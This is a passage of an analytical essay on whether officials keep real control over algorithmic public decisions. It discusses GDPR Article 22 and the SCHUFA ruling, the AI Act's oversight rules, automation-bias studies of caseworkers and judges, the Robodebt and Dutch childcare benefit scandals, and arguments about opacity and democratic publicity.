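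Another of their suggestions, to find out whom people try to influence, is more promising. If regional hospital directors used to take the minister to lunch but now hire consultants who know how the system weighs admissions, they evidently think she no longer decides how the money is divided.

### Where European law draws the line

Courts cannot measure E either, but European law can require them to judge whether a person had any real influence on a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

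European data protection regulators say in their guidance on Article 22 that a decision is still "solely" automated if someone routinely applies a computer's results without any actual influence on the outcome. Under this guidance, a welfare office could not avoid Article 22 by employing a clerk to click "approve" on each of the computer's decisions. The regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer does so and takes other factors into account, Article 22 no longer applies.

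In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case in which one organisation ran the algorithm and the human decision-makers worked for another. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

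The judges disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges held that because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, producing it is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

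The European judges looked at what usually happened after the score arrived. This is nearly the opposite of the American approach in the FCC case, where it was enough that an agency had to approve the figures, however readily it did so. By the European reasoning, if a welfare office nearly always refused housing benefit to people a program scored as likely fraudsters, the score could count as the decision, even if every letter carried a caseworker's name.

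The comparison has limits because the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The judges named no percentage at which a score becomes a decision. A high rate of agreement with a program also doesn't settle whether human control is real. Suppose two caseworkers each follow the program in 97 cases out of 100. One reads every file and finds that the program is usually right, while the other opens no files and departs from the program only when an applicant's lawyer calls. Counting how often they depart from the program cannot distinguish them, but the regulators' questions about competence, authority and relevant data could.

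Governments can also use the exception for decisions that the law authorises. According to the CJEU, such a law must include safeguards, among them the right to have a person intervene, to give one's own view and to challenge the decision. A legislature willing to provide these can therefore automate a good deal, but it has to do so openly. If caseworkers gradually come to follow a score that nobody authorised to decide cases, the SCHUFA judgment may mean that the state needs a statute for the existing practice, and parliament would then have to consider the transfer of authority.

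The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a wider plan to simplify digital law. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until the two sides agree, Article 22 remains in force as it was when the SCHUFA case was decided.

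Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its results, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

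Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the requirements for high-risk systems (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The member states adopted the delay on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as employment, education and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

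*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) criticises rules that require a "human in the loop" for assuming that a person's formal presence makes a decision accountable. It also criticises the AI Act for imposing obligations without a theory of whether regulators can act on them. For example, a developer can publish how its system works, but the regulator may be unable to tell whether the description is accurate. The first criticism is too harsh on Article 14 of the Act, which requires much more than presence. But Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to intervene, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

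Neither law is likely to help with the hospital budget. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, and the AI Act's list covers systems that judge whether a particular person qualifies for care. Both would apply to a program that refused one patient a home nurse, but probably neither would apply to one that moved 200 million euros from the capital to the coast, even though that might affect thousands of patients.

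### Control without a person at the button

Both laws are written for a person who looks at a result and decides whether to accept it. Diplomats and campaigners who wanted to restrict autonomous weapons thought this was too simple, because a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a prompt appears on a screen has little control. They began to call for "meaningful human control" but did not agree on what it meant. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

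They call one condition tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The hospital ministry could test this by changing a reason or a fact. If the government decides that saving years of life matters more than saving the largest number of lives, the system should move money from stroke units to newborn care. If nurses leave the coast, it should stop funding wards there that nobody can staff. A system that passed such tests would satisfy the tracking condition even if no official read every line of the budget, but an official's signature would not make up for failing them.

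The other condition is tracing. For any outcome, it must be possible to find at least one person who helped design or use the system, understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible. Suppose a ward closes because the system misread a change in how hospitals record admissions. The minister accepts responsibility for the budget but doesn't understand how the system works. An engineer at the supplier does understand it, but she thinks her job is to sell forecasts and has never agreed to answer for hospitals. The condition isn't met, because no one both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects.

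This account explains why adding another signature may achieve nothing, and why a system can run for long periods without supervision and still be under human control. But it was not written for democracies, and it includes too little about who may remove the system. A budget program could respond to every good reason and have a responsible, knowledgeable engineer behind it, yet be impossible for any minister or parliament to switch off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that a program that really tracked people's reasons would step aside when they had good reason to want it gone. They may be right, but voters would then depend on the program itself to make their right to dismiss it effective, which is a weak position for people who are supposed to be in charge.

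### Six questions for the hospital minister

A practical test of substantive control can combine these ideas. An official has it over a decision if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Does she have the information that the decision depends on?
2. Does she, or someone who answers to her, have the competence to judge it?
3. Is there enough time to do so before the decision takes effect?
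4. Does she have a real alternative to what the system proposes?
5. Can she refuse the proposal without ruinous cost?
6. Can she, or parliament, replace the system?

The first three determine how often she is informed, which is E in the economists' model. Competence is a separate question because, as the regulators' guidance explains, a reviewer can have the whole file and still be unable to judge it. The fourth and fifth are needed because a real minister, unlike the official in the basic model, may know that a proposal is wrong and have no practical way to change it. The last distinguishes delegation from alienation.

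Suppose the system sends the minister its draft budget on 1 December, and hospitals expect their first payment on 2 January. The draft gives eight regional figures, with a page of explanation for each. It bases the coast's extra 200 million on a forecast of admissions but does not mention the shortage of nurses there, so the minister lacks the fact that would change her mind.

The minister is a lawyer and could not check the forecast herself, but that matters little because ministers have always relied on others for such work. It matters more that those people answer to her, as the ministry's two statisticians still do. If the ministry had only the supplier's help desk, she would have to ask the company that built the system whether it was right.

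A proper check of one region takes a statistician ten working days. There are about twenty working days before the first payment, so the two statisticians can check four of the eight regions. If the draft had arrived on 1 October, they could have checked all eight. The minister's control over half the budget therefore depends on a delivery date in the supplier's contract, which she may never have read.

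To have a real alternative, she needs figures based on different assumptions. She could ask the system for three versions of the budget, but if they differ by 10 million euros and all assume that the coast will find the nurses it needs, they are essentially the same proposal. A crude formula based on population and age might be a better alternative. Its figures would be less accurate, but she could use them to see which of the system's figures were unusual, and somebody would then have to explain those.

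How much harm a refusal does depends mostly on what happens if the minister does not sign. If no money can move without an approved division, a refusal on 20 December leaves the hospitals without January's share of the ten billion euros a year, about 833 million, and the nurses without wages. She has the legal power to refuse but can hardly use it. If the law instead lets hospitals receive a twelfth of last year's amount each month until she decides, the coast loses a few months of its increase and the capital loses nothing, so she can use the same power in practice. The European Union has a rule of this kind for its own budget.

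The contract lasts one year and parliament can repeal the scheme, but the supplier owns the cleaned-up records from which the system learned, and the ministry would need two years to assemble its own. Until then, it would have to use the crude formula or keep paying the supplier. If the formula is tolerable for that long, the answer to the sixth question is yes; otherwise, the mandate can be revoked legally but not in practice.

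This minister has real control over four of the regional figures, if the consequences of refusing them are tolerable and she has something to put in their place. Her control over the other four is only formal. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Ten more statisticians would find more errors in the draft, but she would still sign it if refusing would stop the nurses' wages.

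How often a minister disagrees with the system doesn't show whether her control is real. If she can answer yes to all six questions, she has real control even when she accepts every figure. A minister who takes 5 million from a different region each year to be seen making decisions may have no idea whether she is improving the budget.

Hardly any minister has ever passed this test. Before the AI system arrived, a senior statistician may have divided the money by hand, and the minister may have understood his tables no better than she understands the draft. Anyone who applies the test to the AI system should therefore also apply it to the arrangement it replaces. The minister could at least have consulted a rival statistician, and she could have found a replacement if the first one retired. If the AI system comes with a fallback and staff who can check it, she may have more control than she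 had with the statistician.

The six abilities can be split between the minister and others. Her staff might check the forecast, the finance ministry might keep the formula, and a parliamentary committee might have the power to end the contract. But sharing the work has a drawback that Aghion and Tirole describe for companies with several owners. Each owner gets only part of the benefit from investigating and may leave the work to the others, unless each can easily investigate a little but would find it very hard to investigate a lot. The committee may assume that the minister's statisticians have checked all eight regions. The statisticians, who had time for four, may assume that the finance ministry compared the rest with its formula.

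## Do officials who are meant to check algorithms actually check them?

The hospital minister's two statisticians have time to check four of the eight regional figures. They might still miss mistakes in those four or replace a good figure with a worse one. Researchers have tested how well welfare staff, judges and others supervise automated advice, and official inquiries have reconstructed two national scandals in which supervision failed.

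Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals that call for people to supervise these algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight expected of them.

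People are bad at telling an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they should have. American judges often overrule programs that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, but many do so to detain people the program rated safe to release, and they tend to be harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In some experiments, explaining a recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

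Green also thinks the task itself makes little sense. An agency buys a program because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own. A rule that requires human review can do harm by reassuring legislators who would otherwise reject a faulty program. He would require agencies to show that human review works before they adopt a program.

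He surveyed the policies systematically, but he did not pool the experiments to estimate the size of the problem. Many of the experiments also tested members of the public on unfamiliar tasks. In addition, officials may have a good reason for a decision that looks like a mistake by the program's measure. For instance, a judge might detain a low-risk defendant because the defendant has threatened a witness.

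### Do people trust machines more than experts?

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments, the first with 605 people, the second with 904 and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

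This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiments compared how people responded to algorithmic and human advice. People who deferred too much to both would have shown no special bias towards algorithms.

The second experiment also found "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A reviewer with this bias would correct the algorithm's mistakes about some people but accept its mistakes about others. The civil servants did not show this bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent national scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may not last.

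### Staff who overrode a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which calls need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the program marked a case as a "mandatory" investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

A technical fault then fed the program some wrong data, often zeros in place of a family's real history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate the scores and compare them with what the workers had seen and done.

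The workers often noticed when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60 per cent of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. The social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the program had underestimated, and for 15 per cent of the rest.

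The officials were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases the program marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. They were not supposed to follow the score every time, since it measured only one relevant factor, but social workers still visited many families after a false alarm.

This is strong evidence against the view that people always defer to a machine, because it comes from trained workers handling real calls. But they were well placed to catch this fault, since they had heard the caller and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. If the records had been wrong, the workers and the program could have made the same mistake. The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the program was broken.

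### Caseworkers and judges with language models

A language model gives its user a written answer, which can seem more convincing than a number. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how caseworkers respond to such answers. The 125 participants worked for non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, where they helped clients apply for benefits but did not decide who got them. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, an American benefit for buying food. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that some people saw only correct ones, while others saw suggestions that were right only 53 per cent of the time.

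The suggestions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, and even the worst group of chatbots raised it by 8. The caseworkers were much worse at spotting errors. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group got 38 per cent right, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points. On easy questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two thirds, though this comparison included only four such questions.

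Participants could not tell whether they had a good chatbot. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost none. They also did not agree with the better chatbots significantly more often. They spent about as long on each question as the control group (37 seconds against 38), so they do not seem to have taken extra time to check the answers.

They also rejected a lot of good advice. People whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly. A warning to be more sceptical might therefore have prevented some mistakes and caused others.

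The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. A caseworker who could consult the rule book might do better, though she would also have clients waiting. More than a third of the participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully, but the researchers kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

Judges usually have more time and training, but the evidence about them is mixed and mostly concerns statistical scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes one study in which judges followed a program's pre-trial recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and others in which people often overrode such recommendations. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at picking out relevant facts it lacked.

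There is more evidence about the quality of language models' legal drafts than about how well judges check them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models took the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears disputes over public contracts. Their written judgments contained serious errors of logic and procedure. The examiners caught these errors, but feared that the drafts' "deceptive fluency" would mislead less experienced lawyers.

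In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other errors. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Two cases can't establish how common this is, but they do show that a court can skip a sound review procedure.

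Some agencies may be planning little review. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) contends that the Trump administration has sought to use language models to undo large numbers of regulations "with barely any human oversight".

### When a reviewer adds as many errors as she removes

Suppose a housing office uses a program to decide 1,000 applications, and the program gets 20 wrong. An official reviews all the decisions. She corrects 10 of the errors but wrongly reverses 1 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 10 new errors. The office still has about 20 wrong decisions, and about half of them now affect different families.

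The result depends heavily on how good the program was to begin with:

| Program's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| 20 | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |
| 2 | 1 | about 10 | about 11 |

If a share p of a program's decisions is wrong, an official's review reduces the number of errors only if she is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. She must be more than 9 times as likely when 10 per cent of decisions are wrong, more than 49 times when 2 per cent are wrong, and more than 499 times when 0.2 per cent are wrong. As the program improves, she therefore has to become much better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones for her review to reduce errors, although she sees fewer errors to learn from.

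Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. If the 10 errors she fixes would have left families homeless, and the 10 she adds only move people a few places down a waiting list, the review is well worth having.

She could also do much better by reviewing only the applications most likely to contain errors. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are among 100 unusual applications, such as those from people who have just separated or changed jobs. If she reviews only those 100 with the same skill, she fixes seven or eight errors and introduces about one. She could also spend ten times as long on each application, which would probably make her more accurate.

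All this assumes that everyone agrees on what a correct decision is. A reviewer who compares each decision with the office's rules will never find an error in the rules themselves, and such errors caused most of the harm in Australia and the Netherlands.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their earnings. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated it and reported in July 2023.

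Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings only for longer periods, such as a whole year. Officials used to investigate when the two did not match, often by asking employers for pay records, but they could follow up only about 20,000 cases a year. Under a new scheme that began in 2015, a computer sent the person a letter asking her to explain the difference. If she did not reply or could not find old payslips, the program spread her earnings evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average. By late 2016 the scheme was starting about 20,000 cases a week.

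Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. The program would average her 13,000 dollars of earnings over all 26 fortnights, count 500 dollars as income in each fortnight she was on benefits, and claim back part of her benefit.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that mentioned the law would need to change. But the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards stated that no legislation was needed. Holmes found that Morrison should have asked why the advice had changed and that, by not asking, he allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding.

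He did not need to understand any software to ask that question. He could also have asked for one worked example, such as the case of the woman who lost her job, and seen the flaw in a few minutes.

Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on these cases, wrote to the head of her department in early 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because rulings at that level were not published, few other people could use them. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about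 433,000 people.

The software did what its designers intended, so a reviewer who checked only its arithmetic would have approved every debt. A clerk who averaged the same earnings by hand would have broken the same law, so most of the fault lay with the policy and the officials and ministers who kept it going. But automation made it possible to apply an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and removed many of the officials who might have noticed that a particular debt made no sense.

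### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and later wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud. A parliamentary committee described what happened in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), and a second inquiry reported in 2024.

Parents received the allowance in advance and had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority usually demanded the whole year's allowance back. A family that received 10,000 euros and could document only 1,800 euros of its 2,000 euro share might have to repay all 10,000. After a highly publicised fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013, politicians demanded tougher enforcement. Investigators began to treat every client of a suspect childminding agency as a possible fraudster, and stopped their payments before establishing what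 each family had done.

The authority also used a program that gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to officials for checking. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the program's indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, which was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who checked these applications did not learn why the applications had received high scores. The officials could therefore examine each file, but not assess the reasons it had been flagged.

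Ministers had a clear public warning in August 2017, when the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had wrongly stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. The Ombudsman recommended compensation. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, had reached much the same conclusion in a memo that March. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. Ministers could not easily have known about her memo, but they could have asked for the Eindhoven files and had an independent lawyer read a dozen of them.

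Asking whether the repayment rule was lawful would have helped less in the Netherlands than in Australia, because the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, until October 2019. The parliamentary committee blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

In *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection about AI and Swedish democracy, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue that most AI scandals are explained by institutions that were unprepared or neglected their duties, rather than by technology. That is largely true of the Dutch affair. Human investigators, not the program, singled out the Eindhoven families, and the repayment rule would have ruined people however the authority had found them. But the program itself was also flawed, because its use of citizenship helped determine which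 parents came under suspicion.

### What makes review work?

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline workers did well partly because they had the original records and time to consult them, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had nothing to consult and spent less than 40 seconds on a typical question.

Experience from before the program is hard to preserve. Someone who joined the hotline after 2016 may never have judged a call without a score. One remedy is to have staff decide first and see the program's answer afterwards. Green considers this promising because it has improved people's use of algorithms in experiments. It takes about as long as deciding without the program, so a busy agency could probably do this only for a sample of cases. Even a sample would give staff practice and show how often the program was wrong.

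The right remedy also depends on why people follow bad advice. According to an AI safety report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, users overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. More time and better access to records should help officials who overlook these signs. Officials who notice something odd but defer anyway need to know how often the system has been wrong in similar cases, so somebody has to tell them how earlier decisions turned out.

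The official must also be able to act on what she finds. Vinge and Fjaestad point out that an individual employee often finds it difficult to reject a decision that a system has proposed. These conditions resemble the six questions for the hospital minister, but Robodebt and the Dutch affair show the need for another. Review can correct a bad rule only if the people who apply it can report the problem to someone who has to investigate and reply. Taylor and Palmen both understood what was wrong, but neither had the power to stop it.

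No published experiment seems to have tested ministers, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to them. Even for civil servants, the OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* lists automation bias and selective adherence as risks and calls for more research. A health minister has much less chance than a caseworker to learn when to trust the system. The caseworker handles many similar cases and may soon hear from a client if one goes wrong, whereas the minister divides the hospital budget once a year and nobody can show her what a different division would have achieved.

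A minister also works further from the evidence. The hotline workers heard the caller, but she usually sees a summary or a draft. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that officials come to depend on such drafts because approving a polished one takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. The difference between what an official approves and what she can realistically check is called the verification gap, and it is probably wider for a minister than for almost anyone who works for her.

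Ministers do have some advantages. They have staff, can commission a second opinion and can change a rule instead of correcting its results one by one. They also have to defend their decisions in public, and some research suggests that people who expect to answer for a decision are less prone to automation bias. But the Australian and Dutch ministers had all of these advantages. They were also under pressure to save money or catch fraudsters, and the people warning them were saying that a popular policy was harming the innocent.

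## Can citizens hold a government to account if its reasoning is opaque?

Australia's royal commission on Robodebt could explain why the government had claimed money that people did not owe, because the rule was simple and officials had left memos and briefings about it. An inquiry into the hospital budget might collect just as many documents and still not learn why the system gave the coast 200 million euros more. A system is opaque when the people affected by it, or responsible for it, cannot learn why it produced a result. Opacity conflicts with publicity, the requirement that citizens can learn and challenge the reasons for public decisions.

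### Three causes of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Companies and governments keep some algorithms secret. Most people lack the technical training to understand an algorithm even when they can see it. And some machine-learning models are too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built them.

Secrecy is the easiest cause of opacity to fix, because parliament can make disclosure a condition of buying the system. One objection is that people would exploit the information: if hospitals knew that the system counted overnight admissions, some would keep patients in overnight. The philosopher Seth Lazar replies in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that a government owes its explanations to the whole political community, so it can give sensitive ones to elected representatives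 in private. That would stop hospitals from gaming the system, but citizens would have to trust those representatives without seeing the explanations themselves.

Education could reduce technical illiteracy, and not every voter would need to learn to program. People who cannot read a company's accounts still benefit when journalists and rival accountants can. Similarly, a democracy needs enough people who understand algorithms and work for neither the government nor its supplier.

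Disclosure and education help much less when the obstacle is a model's complexity. Lazar describes models that weigh billions or even trillions of relations among variables, and whose results can jump when an input changes slightly. A hospital director with a computer science degree and a complete copy of such a model still could not say why her ward had lost its funding. Only research could make such models explainable. In the meantime, a government can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model that lets officials see how much each factor contributed, even if its predictions are somewhat worse.

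The three causes also reinforce one another. Outside researchers cannot study a model that its owner keeps secret, and officials who do not understand the technology may not know what to ask the supplier to disclose.

### The argument from publicity

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari argued in 2022 that opacity can make a public decision illegitimate even when the decision is correct. They start from the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people have an interest in seeing that the state treats them as equals, as well as in being equals. People disagree about justice and often misjudge each other's interests, so they have good reason not to take equal treatment on trust. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

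1. A decision by an official or a court is democratically legitimate only if it serves the aims of the elected lawmakers, rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of the case, and makes those reasons accessible.
2. Machine learning classifies a case by its statistical resemblance to earlier cases, which may not be a reason of this kind.
3. Machine learning is often so opaque that nobody can find out what its result depended on.
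4. Accuracy shows, at most, that the decisions serve the lawmakers' aims.
5. Accuracy alone therefore cannot make the use of machine learning legitimate.

A speeding fine illustrates the second premise. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports car drivers often speed. Even if she was speeding, the type of car would be the wrong reason to fine her.

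This premise is much weaker for policies than for decisions about individuals. A minister who divides a budget among eight regions ought to rely on statistics, and it is not unfair to the capital to compare it with other cities. Language models weaken the premise further, because they can quote a rule and explain in writing how it applies to the facts of a case. The argument then depends mostly on the third premise and on whether the written reasons have anything to do with the result.

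The three theorists would allow some opaque systems in government. Officials have never explained some steps in their work, such as a police officer's judgement that a driver matches her licence photograph, and automating these steps takes nothing away from citizens. For other work, they would let an institution use an opaque system if the institution publicly justified adopting it and kept such systems out of the bodies that hear appeals. The managers of a closed hospital ward could then appeal to a panel of people. But if the panel could not learn why the system had cut the capital's money, it would have no reasoning to review. It could only redo the budget itself, which is the work the ministry bought the system to do.

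### Who is owed an explanation?

Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it takes to have authority. He imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to stop littering. A computer picks them at random, informs them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that someone else dropped. Nobody can tell a real constable from an impostor, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority. In his view, publicity is part of what makes power legitimate, and a government that exercised power well but out of public view would lack something essential.

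He also thinks that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, because they act in its name and with its permission. If an unauthorised program gives a woman exactly the housing benefit she is entitled to, her fellow citizens have grounds for complaint even if she has none. The government therefore need not send everyone a personal explanation of every decision, but it must be able to produce one on request, and a "reasonably competent" citizen must be able to tell from it whether officials are using their power properly.

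For the hospital budget, such a citizen would need to know which rules the system applied, which data it used and whether those data were suitable evidence. She would also need to know whether the system treated similar regions alike, and whether a small change in the data, or another model that predicted equally well, would have moved the money elsewhere. She would need a record of who made each choice and who authorised that person to make it, in a chain going back to parliament and the voters.

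Lazar believes that governments can provide all of this without a detailed technical account of how a model works. He is right about most of the list, since a ministry can publish its rules, its data and the names of those responsible whatever software it uses. But he also wants citizens to know that the system decided for the right reasons, and not, for example, because of a correlation unrelated to the causes of illness. That is difficult to establish without looking inside the model or testing it extensively.

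Lazar thinks a community that relies on a process it cannot understand is less self-governing, even if the process gives it good hospitals. He compares it to a person who makes successful choices in life by following a horoscope and being lucky. She seems less in charge of her own life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good.

### Human officials hide their reasons too

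People often do not know why they made a decision, and officials sometimes invent respectable reasons afterwards. If a democracy can tolerate this, holding algorithms to a higher standard may seem unfair.

This reply works against anyone who wants complete insight into a model, because voters have never had that kind of insight into a minister. But Lazar points out that an institution can explain a decision without revealing anyone's private thoughts. It can show what evidence officials had, what procedure they followed, what reasons they gave at the time and whether they treated similar cases alike. The inquiries in Australia and the Netherlands investigated these things with the help of internal memos.

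A single system that drafts the whole budget leaves fewer written records than a minister does, because it has no colleagues who disagree with it by email. But investigators can rerun the system a thousand times, changing one fact each time, to see which facts affect its decision, which they cannot do with a minister. They can do this only if the supplier keeps the version that made the decision and the data it received, and lets outsiders use both.

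### Is a good justification enough?

Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht argued for limited transparency in *Artificial Intelligence, Transparency, and Public Decision-Making* (2020). They mention a sketch from the British comedy series *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details and says, "Computer says no." The answer is absurd because it gives no reason, and it would be just as absurd if the official showed the claimant the algorithm.

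One proposal is for governments to publish their reasons but not the whole decision-making process. Politicians would justify the goals they set for a system, and the system would give justifications for its results in ordinary language. For example, a customer might learn from a bank's program that she needs more collateral because a certain share of borrowers with as little as hers failed to repay. Officials could keep their discussions of the goals private, so that they could ask naive questions and change their minds without embarrassment. The public would also find a short justification easier to use than thousands of pages of code and minutes.

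This is sensible advice for informing people, but the two researchers were asking what would lead the public to see decisions as legitimate, and an invented reason can persuade people as well as a true one. They recognise the danger of "window-dressing", and answer that officials who must give reasons in public tend to prepare better ones. Research on lobbyists in the European Union suggests that people need serious arguments even behind closed doors. Officials may behave this way because they know a colleague could expose them. Fear of exposure does not constrain a program, so the argument does not easily apply to reasons that a program writes.

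Lazar distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision is permissible, from an explanation, which shows how and why it came about. He argues that citizens cannot learn from a justification whether the right people made the decision in the right way. A justification is also least useful when a decision was wrong, because there may be no good one to give and citizens still need to know what happened.

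A justification can be enough when it is so complete that anyone could reach the same decision from it. Nobody needs to know how a mathematician thought of a proof if they can check each line. Similarly, anyone can check a funding formula based on population and age, because those inputs determine how much each region gets. A paragraph about ageing residents and long waiting lists may be true, but it could justify giving the coast either 150 million or 200 million euros. If the coast got 200 million, residents of the capital could reasonably ask why it needed the extra 50 million.

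### Checking results instead of reasons

Patients take medicines that work for reasons nobody fully understands. A government might likewise ask auditors to check whether an opaque system's decisions turn out well. Lazar replies that public decisions often lack the conditions this comparison relies on. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors and believe that the doctors want them to recover.

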